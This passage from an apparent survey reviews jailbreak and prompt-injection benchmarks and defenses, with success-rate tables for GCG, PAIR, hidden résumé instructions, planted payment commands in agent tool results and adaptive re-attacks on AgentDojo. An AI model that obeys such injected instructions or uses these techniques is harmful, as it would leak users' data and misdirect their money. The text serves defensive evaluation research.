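| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 30%, including 10% from AdvBench |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 45%, including 18% from AdvBench |

Because of this shared ancestry, good scores on two of these datasets are weaker evidence than good scores on two unrelated ones.

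JailbreakBench has a leaderboard built with RobustBench's code but no counterpart to AutoAttack. Chao and colleagues left the attack method open because they expected researchers to write a new attack for each defense. They also stored the exact prompts that earlier attacks had produced, along with the models' responses. Such archives make old results reproducible, but they also make static evaluations very easy to run. Chao and colleagues suggested training safer models on the prompts too, after which the prompts could no longer serve as a test.

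Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the stored prompts, the scoring instructions or the list of behaviors.

### Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM

GCG's suffixes don't look like language, and they tend to stop working if someone changes a few characters. Researchers had built a defense based on each of these weaknesses by the end of 2023.

A perplexity filter looks for unnatural text. It runs the prompt through a language model, which assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

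perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

If the model gives each of 40 tokens in an ordinary request a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If an attacker then adds a suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to 100, and a filter with a lower threshold blocks it. Some filters also check short stretches of the prompt separately. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, so an attacker can't hide it from these filters by adding more ordinary text.

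SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and collects the model's responses. If most of the copies fail to jailbreak the model, SmoothLLM returns one of the safe responses. Suppose a suffix has 20 characters and fails if any of them changes. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a copy of the suffix survives intact with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that more than half of ten copies survive is less than one in 2,000. A model can often still understand an ordinary sentence with 10% of its letters changed.

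Both defenses therefore depend on what GCG's output looks like, and they do little against a harmful request in fluent English. Chao and colleagues tested this on Vicuna, an open chatbot, by taking attacks that had worked without a defense and rerunning them with each defense in place.

| Attack on Vicuna | Form of the text | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
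| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | Readable | 69% | 69% | 55% |
| Hand-written role-play template | Readable | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Template with random search | Readable, plus an optimized suffix | 89% | 88% | 68% |

Anyone who tested only on GCG would have concluded that each defense nearly solved the problem. The filter made no difference to PAIR, and a stronger attack can't explain the failure, because PAIR was the weaker attack on the undefended model. This pattern distinguishes benchmark overfitting from an ordinary drop in scores. The role-play template had been public since March 2023, before GCG existed, so the designers of both defenses could have tested against it.

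SmoothLLM did better on some other models. On Llama 2, it reduced the success rate of the random-search attack from 90% to 0%, while the perplexity filter only reduced it to 73%. The readable template alone was probably not enough to jailbreak Llama 2, so the attack depended on its fragile suffix. On GPT-4, SmoothLLM only reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%.

Alexander Robey, the lead designer of SmoothLLM, also helped create JailbreakBench, so he and his colleagues published these weaknesses in a defense they had built themselves. They also stressed that this was about the easiest test a defense could face, since nobody had adapted the attacks to either defense.

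### Training against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, a training method that keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and continually uses GCG to update them against the current version of the model. The model learns to refuse these prompts and also trains on ordinary conversations to stay useful. Mądry and colleagues had done much the same for images.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a model with the same starting point and similar training but no R2D2. These are the success rates across HarmBench's text behaviors:

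| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 taught the model more than how to recognize gibberish, because it also protected against two kinds of readable jailbreak that were not used in training. But it lowered GCG's success rate by 64 points and TAP's by less than 6, although the two attacks were about equally strong against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues reported this gap and suggested training on several different attacks. The gap was visible because HarmBench included 18 attack methods, and it would not have appeared in tests that used only GCG.

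HarmBench's large comparison left out filters and other defenses outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues explained that testing each of these requires an adaptive attack, which a fixed set of attack methods can't provide. RobustBench had excluded some image defenses for a similar reason.

Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defense by Andy Zou and other researchers, was a response to defenses that depend on the form of the attack. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. Circuit Breakers trains the model to move the states associated with harmful output far from where they were, while keeping those associated with ordinary output nearly the same. A model that starts a harmful answer then tends to lapse into incoherent text. Because the training targets what the model is about to produce, the defense should in principle work whether the prompt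 is gibberish, a persuasive story or something nobody has tried.

This is a better reason to expect protection against new attacks than either weakness of GCG's suffixes. But the training still needs examples of harmful output, and an attacker can look for harmful answers that produce internal states unlike those in the examples. Adaptive attacks later defeated the defense. Rando and colleagues say that no one can formally analyze or quantify the security provided by filters, random changes to the input, or training on a model's internal states.

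### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Reported success rates for GCG vary widely between papers. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Zou and colleagues reported a rate of 56% when they optimized a separate suffix for each request. Mazeika and colleagues measured 34.5% on HarmBench's ordinary requests. Chao and colleagues measured only 3% on JailbreakBench, and attributed their low figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter scorer.

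Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, which they said might take human judgment to recognize. The automatic scorer associated with AdvBench is much cruder and records a success whenever the response contains no stock refusal phrases. When Mazeika and colleagues gave this scorer random harmless paragraphs, it counted about 72% of them as successful jailbreaks.

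Souly and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they repeated the experiment, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent, and one about explosives contained nothing an attacker could use. Souly and colleagues proposed a scorer that has a language model judge whether the response is a refusal, and how specific and convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a range of 0 to 1,

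score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales gets 0, the same as a refusal.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared nine scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The scorer that searches for refusal phrases rated responses 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so a researcher who used it to find the most dangerous jailbreak would have tended to pick a weak one. The correlation was 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, and 0.85 and 0.90 for two versions of the StrongREJECT scorer. The refusal-phrase scorer did badly partly because the jailbreaks tended to make the models less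 capable, so a model that stopped refusing often gave a poor answer.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT still define a successful attack differently. HarmBench counts malicious code as a success even if it doesn't run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether the model's safeguards held, not how well it programs. StrongREJECT gives a low score to an answer that doesn't help the attacker. A developer checking refusal training might prefer HarmBench's definition, and someone estimating real harm might prefer StrongREJECT's. The two measures are easy to confuse when papers report both as an "attack success rate".

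*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three scorers on eight attacks against three open models, using the 50-request AdvBench subset. The table shows averages over the models for four of the attacks. The scores in the last column come from a language model that followed Souly and colleagues' written criteria but was not the model they had used.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
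| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks according to the first two scorers and the weakest according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the third scorer was evidently more accurate for this attack. For the other attacks, the table doesn't show which scorer is right, because the responses had no human labels. Neither the second nor the third scorer is always the stricter of the two.

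They also sent Llama 2 the original 50 requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each. Llama 2 had refused all 50 when asked once. Over 100 attempts, every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that passed the StrongREJECT criteria. That 50% may be too high, because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 gives a scorer 100 chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favor. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

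*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six scorers on two sets of responses that people had labeled. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JADES's designers had created the first set, which could have given it an advantage, but a competing scorer's designers had created the second. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, and HarmBench's classifier came third.

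JailbreakBench's scoring method did worse. On the second set it agreed with people on 85.5% of responses, but more than a third of the responses it labeled successful were failures. The published figures imply about 30 failures counted as successes and about 18 successes missed. These errors partly cancel, so the method would have given an attack success rate of 26% where people found 22%. A rate can therefore look accurate even when many individual scores are wrong. Mu used a different judge model from JailbreakBench's, which may account for some of the errors.

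A scorer's measured accuracy also varies with who tests it. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time in Mazeika and colleagues' test, 78.3% in Chao and colleagues' and 88.3% on Mu's first set. Chao and colleagues' test included 100 harmless exchanges chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the classifier flagged many of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reviewed labels from HarmBench and StrongREJECT by hand and found that neither reliably identified responses that would help someone do harm.

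### The same datasets in 2026

Several defense papers from 2026 still rely on these datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested defensive instructions on AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets. They found that adding sample conversations made one kind of instruction slightly safer and another up to 21.2% less safe. The six known jailbreak techniques they used included the role-play template from March 2023. When Chao and colleagues tried that template in 2024, it failed on every request to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they suspected OpenAI had blocked it because it was so popular.

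Other researchers use AdvBench to build a defense and a different set to test it. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AdvBench requests to find which of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) matter most for safety. Adding noise to the top 1% in a version of Llama 3 raised the attack success rate from 15.3% to 59.1% on HarmBench and from 30.5% to 67.5% on a third dataset, WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak result strengthens the evidence that the method found something general, because HarmBench borrows from AdvBench.

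*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls HarmBench "especially valuable for iterative safety training". The 100 behaviors reserved for development are suitable for that use, but the 410 test behaviors are not.

These papers show that new work still builds on the datasets, though not how common the datasets are in the field as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues ran the 50-request subset in October 2026, and two of their three target models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, dated from 2023. Using older models makes comparison with earlier papers easier but provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

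Tehabsim and colleagues studied jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. One detector compares each new prompt with a stored collection that includes 100 AdvBench requests. The released test data for one suffix attack repeated the same underlying request with different suffixes. To get more variety, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the suffixes with 850 separately worded requests, including 520 from AdvBench. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench.

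## AgentDojo and other prompt-injection benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

The theft of invoices from the email assistant was an indirect prompt injection, so called because the attacker never talks to the model directly. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a hiring manager who asks a language model whether each applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming tool. One applicant adds a sentence to the résumé, in white text on a white background, telling the model to answer yes. The manager can't see it, but the model receives all the text in the file and may obey.

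The model gets the manager's question and the résumé as one continuous text, and nothing in it reliably marks where the trusted part ends. A filter also can't just look for harmful requests, as it might with jailbreaks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that an instruction to transfer fifty dollars is fine from the user but an attack if it arrives in a document.

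### Five early suites

The first suites tested models that could only write text. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 563,000 attacks from an online game. Players protected a pretend bank account with written instructions to a model, and other players tried to talk the model into letting them in. A program could score attacks simply by looking for the words "access granted". Players saw the attacks on their own accounts and copied the ones that worked, so a few tricks spread through the whole game. The benchmark has 775 attacks that override the instructions and 569 that extract the password. All are direct injections, typed straight into the prompt.

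Liu and colleagues' suite, Open-Prompt-Injection, puts the attack in the data. It covers seven text tasks, such as spam detection, and an attack succeeds if the model performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. They tested ten defenses against five attacks, found no defense sufficient, and asked future researchers to use those five attacks "as a minimal baseline".

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, built a suite called BIPIA from emails, news articles, tables and programming questions, with 250 malicious instructions of 50 types. They reserved half of the types for testing, much as the organizers of KDD Cup 99 had done with 14 attack types, and offered the other half as training data, which developers of detectors later used. Among the 25 models they tested, the more capable ones tended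 to be easier to attack on text tasks, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

By 2024 language models were increasingly working as agents. An agent calls tools, such as functions that send an email or make a payment, and uses the results to decide what to do next. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. Each case starts partway through a task, as if the agent had already called the right tool. The agent receives a prepared result containing an attack, and the test checks whether it then does what the attacker wanted. An agent based on GPT-4 did so 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when a stock sentence telling it to disregard earlier instructions came before the attack. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent helped the user, so an agent that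 ignored every tool result would get a perfect score.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with ten scenarios, from finance to autonomous driving, and more than 400 tools. It includes attacks on an agent's memory and standing instructions as well as on the data it reads. The attacker can also add tools to the agent's toolkit, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses them.

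### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates whole tasks in four workplaces, each with working tools, invented data and realistic requests. It pairs every request with every attack goal in the same workplace.

| Simulated workplace | User tasks | Attack goals | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
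| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Online banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one AgentDojo banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants money sent to another account. AgentDojo inserts the attack text into data the agent must read to do the user's task. The agent works step by step, and its tool calls change the simulated accounts. Afterwards, one program checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

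They report three measures:

benign utility = share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack

utility under attack = share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects

attack success rate = share of the 629 cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

The last two metrics needn't add up to 100%, because an agent can fail to complete both the user's task and the attacker's. An agent that does nothing scores 0% on all three, so the ASR means little without the other two metrics.

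The default attack is a short notice telling the agent that it must do another task before the user's. It addresses the model by name and is written as if from the user, who is also named. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases against an agent based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Removing the names lowered the rate only to 45.8%, but using the wrong name for the user cut it to 23.2%. Results also varied greatly between workplaces and goals. In the Slack workplace, 92% of attacks worked, while one travel goal, booking an expensive hotel and also emailing out personal data, was never achieved.

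Debenedetti and colleagues did not want AgentDojo's default attack to become the standard test. They described AgentDojo as "not a static test suite" and hoped that others would add new tasks, defenses and adaptive attacks. They argued that a fixed set would be unsatisfactory because it is very easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. One of them, Florian Tramèr, had led the 2020 study that broke thirteen image defenses. Their results also showed that the default attack understated the risk, since choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

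Most users nevertheless ran the default attack, which may not be strong against some models. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version of it succeeded against undefended Llama 3.3 in only 6% of cases, while the plainest wording tried succeeded in 63%, so anyone who tested only the default would have thought the model fairly safe.

AgentDojo soon became the usual test for new defenses. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it was the newest benchmark with many varied cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used it to study machine-generated attacks. Meta was the only one of the four companies in VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents to report AgentDojo results. The suite has also grown, and some recent papers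 use a version with 949 cases, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may come from different versions of the test.

### Spotlighting and sandwiching

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, changes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It comes in three forms. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly. In each case the developer also tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

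Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents of their own, with attacks that tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. For GPT-3.5 summarizing documents, delimiting roughly halved the attacks' success rate, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero. They recommended against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them.

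The version of spotlighting built into AgentDojo, however, is delimiting, which its inventors advised people not to use. Later papers that report poor results for "spotlighting" on AgentDojo are generally describing this version. The stronger forms have limits too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that inserting marks into the text works mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which makes the model less likely to read them as a command.

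Prompt sandwiching, an even simpler defense, repeats the user's request after every tool result so that the model reads the real task last. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, it lowered the success rate of the default attack from 51% to 29% and slightly raised benign utility, probably because the reminder keeps the agent focused on the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues expected that an attacker could get around it by telling the model in advance to ignore the repetition.

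### MELON

MELON, the defense by Zhu and colleagues, relies on the fact that a hijacked agent does the same thing whatever the user asked for. Suppose a user wants a summary of an email that contains a planted payment instruction. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same email but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the agent tries to make the same payment in both runs, the instruction can't have come from the user, and MELON stops the agent before it pays. The agent may reach the payment at different steps in the two runs, so MELON keeps a list of every tool call from the second run. It also compares calls by similarity of meaning because their details can vary.

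With MELON, the default attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 0.95% of cases, but benign utility fell from 80% to 68%. The defense also roughly doubles the number of model calls. MELON checks only tool calls, and of the 66 attacks that got past it across three models, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, for instance by talking the user into an expensive purchase.

The paper's title calls the defense provable. The proof concerns a version that makes n extra runs with different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores. If attacks have an expected score μ above the alarm threshold θ, then

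chance of missing an attack ≤ e^(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. But the bound assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when they all use the same model on the same text. It also doesn't cover an attacker who finds a wording that brings μ below θ.

### Meta SecAlign

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to ignore injections. They took ordinary instructions paired with data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and inserted an unrelated question into the data. They then trained the model to favor answers to the original instruction over answers to the inserted question. Untrusted data goes in a separate message type so that the model can identify it.

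In an earlier version of the method, the inserted question always came last, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which on AgentDojo was often the user's own request. A model trained this way had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but completed only 15.5% of tasks and often returned nothing. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the insertions at the beginning of the data. The Llama 3.3 model they started from completed 59.8% of tasks with an ASR of 14.7%. The resulting model completed 84.5% with an ASR of 1.9%, but a ranking by ASR alone would have placed it below the earlier version.

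None of the training examples came from AgentDojo, so the low score reflects some generalization. But the training attacks were simple and fixed, and the model did not withstand Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

### CaMeL and the tool filter

CaMeL, whose designers include Debenedetti and Tramèr, doesn't rely on the model to resist planted instructions. It divides the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a program in a restricted form of Python. The second reads the untrusted data, for example to find the amount on a bill, but can't call any tools. A separate program then carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against security rules. If a planted instruction changes the address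 the agent should email a file to, the second model may be fooled, but the rules can still block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

AgentDojo's own tool filter is similar but cruder. Before reading any data, the agent picks the tools it needs for the task and loses access to the rest. An agent that has to summarize emails can read them but not send any. Debenedetti and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 7.5% with the filter, and noted that in 17% of their cases the user's task already requires every tool the attacker needs.

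Delimiting, sandwiching and Meta SecAlign all depend on the model resisting the injected text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts training like Meta SecAlign's in the same category as CaMeL, but nothing outside a trained model stops it from making a bad tool call. MELON doesn't need to recognize the injected text, but it needs the agent to react to it in much the same way in both runs. CaMeL and the tool filter limit what the agent can do even when the injection has fooled a model, which is a better reason to expect them to withstand new attacks. Some defenses of this kind also held up in *AutoDojo*'s adaptive tests. But some attacks break no rule. If the user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing persuades the model to choose it, the agent has used only permitted tools.

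### An output filter with a perfect score

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried a much simpler defense in which a language model rewrote every tool result before the agent saw it, leaving out anything that looked like an injected instruction. They gave this filter the user's task and used the same prompt for every benchmark.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo. The figures for MELON, CaMeL and PromptArmor (which also uses a language model to find and remove injections) come from their own papers, so small differences between defenses mean little.

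| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting (delimiting) | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Sandwiching | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| MELON with sandwiching | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor | – | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Output filter | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

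The filter matched CaMeL's attack success rate and completed more tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest. That is hard to reconcile with utility scores of 53.6% and 83.0%, although the two scores come from separate experiments.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their result mainly as evidence against the benchmark. They checked that the models in the filter couldn't have memorized AgentDojo, which came out after those models' training data ended. The filter could recognize many of the attacks without having seen them before, because they contain special tags and stock phrases. The attacks in InjecAgent had also become outdated. The stock sentence that nearly doubled the success rate against GPT-4 in 2024 reduced it against GPT-4o, from 8.3% to 3.8%, probably because it made the attack more obvious.

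### Faults in the benchmarks

They also found errors in AgentDojo's scoring. In some cases the attack text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack couldn't finish the task. Other checks were too strict. One task asked the agent to send somebody a summary, and the agent failed if that person received two messages instead of one. After repairs, an undefended GPT-4o agent's measured utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%, so about 11 points of the apparent damage from attacks had come from errors in the test.

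Agent Security Bench had a bigger problem. It adds the attacker's tools to the short list that the agent works from, even if the agent didn't select them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attack tools, the ASR fell from about 74% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues had stated that their attacker can add tools to the toolkit, for instance through a marketplace for third-party software, so this wasn't exactly a bug. But readers who took the 74% as a measure of how often planted text hijacks an agent were badly misled. With the output filter, the ASR on the original version was still 16%, higher than for an undefended agent on the repaired version. The 16% also contradicts Bhagwatkar and colleagues' claim of perfect security on all the benchmarks they used.

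The tools in Agent Security Bench return the same text whatever the agent asks, and the score depends only on which tools it calls. Some models got full marks for utility by calling every tool at every step. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advised researchers to stop using results from this suite and from InjecAgent. But they credited AgentDojo with "an instrumental role" in starting the field and released a corrected version of it.

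### A staged attack on one workplace

To find out how much the weak attacks had inflated the defenses' results, they attacked two of the defenses in AgentDojo's Slack workplace in three stages, trying each new stage only if the previous one had failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven new templates that disguise the instruction as routine, trustworthy information about the data, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack for the defense to detect. In the third, a language model rewrote the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defense.

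| Cumulative ASR | PromptArmor | Output filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing attack | 8.0% | 0% |
| After new templates | 72.0% | 12.5% |
| After adaptive rewriting | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's losses came in the second stage, before the attacker used any feedback from it, which suggests that it had relied on how the old attacks looked. The comparison is imperfect because seven templates also give the attacker more attempts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also wrote the templates while testing a rival to their own defense. Their filter had a perfect score on the standard test and did better than PromptArmor here, but it still let through almost a third of the attacks.

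### AgentDyn and other successors

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) changed the user's tasks rather than the attacks. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after seeing some data. In the rest, the agent can work out every step from the request alone, so a defense that holds the agent to its first plan can look both safe and useful. AgentDojo's data also contains few legitimate instructions, so a defense loses little by ignoring every instruction in the data. On real websites, the agent often has to follow such instructions, for example to log in before paying.

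AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 test cases in shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defense on AgentDyn | Benign utility | ASR |
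| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting (delimiting) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks because it fixes its plan before reading any data, so its attack success rate of 0% is not an achievement here. Li and colleagues also tested PIGuard and DRIFT, which members of their team had developed earlier, and reported that both lost much of their utility as well.

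All of AgentDyn's tasks need replanning, compared with 6% of AgentDojo's, and real work presumably falls somewhere between. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so that the agents would finish their tasks. A deployed system could ask, and a defense that constrains actions might depend on it. CaMeL's score of zero shows that it can't do this kind of task on its own, but not how often users would run into the problem.

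Li and colleagues kept AgentDojo's default attack template. They focused on slightly older models because they suspected that developers had trained many newer ones, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on widely used templates like this one. They offered no direct evidence for this, and developers rarely publish their training data. If they are right, a new model's low attack success rate on the default attack may show only that the model has learned to recognize the template.

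Researchers have begun to use AgentDyn alongside AgentDojo rather than in place of it. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both to test a defense that checks each action before the agent takes it. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo on top of the two and added a program that writes new attacks for each defense. Other researchers have started to build the tests automatically, and *MetaPI* (2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection benchmarks.

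## New attacks on benchmarked defenses, 2025 and 2026

Many of the low attack success rates reported on AgentDojo were measured with one short notice, the default attack that its creators released in 2024. A tester can check how much a score depends on that notice by keeping the defended system unchanged and writing new attacks. American and British government testers had done this by January 2025.

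### The January 2025 government tests

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tested them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

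The testers scored the attacks on tasks they had not used when writing them, so the rise can't come from tuning to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three workplaces. But all these tests used the same model, so they don't show whether the attacks would work on a different one.

In another experiment, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate across five attack goals rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to nearly 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

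The testers also added goals that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted website, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. They often succeeded with these too. AgentDojo's scores had not covered attacks with these goals, however the attacks were worded.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

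The largest set of re-attacks on language-model defenses is the one by Nasr and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker, which needs access to the model's internal calculations. They used it on only one defense because such attacks are still unreliable on language models.
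- A reinforcement-learning attacker, a language model that sees the target's output and a score after each attempt. It had 32 sessions of five attempts per case, and training adjusted it toward whatever had scored well.
- A search attacker, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts after reading the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
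- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

Eight of the twelve defenses are for agents. The table shows attack success rates against them on 80 AgentDojo cases, first with the default attack and then with the search attacker. Meta SecAlign is itself a defense, so the other rows in its column combine it with a second defense. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors.

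| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |
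| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |

Meta SecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the whole of AgentDojo, compared with 5% on these 80 cases. For spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues report a rise from as low as 1% to above 95%, but the 1% comes from adding spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, which had a rate of only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely affected the success rate of even the default attack.

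The default attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test on that model can't show whether any defense helps. The search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching make models no more robust. The lower rate with spotlighting may not be real protection, since they ran the search once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

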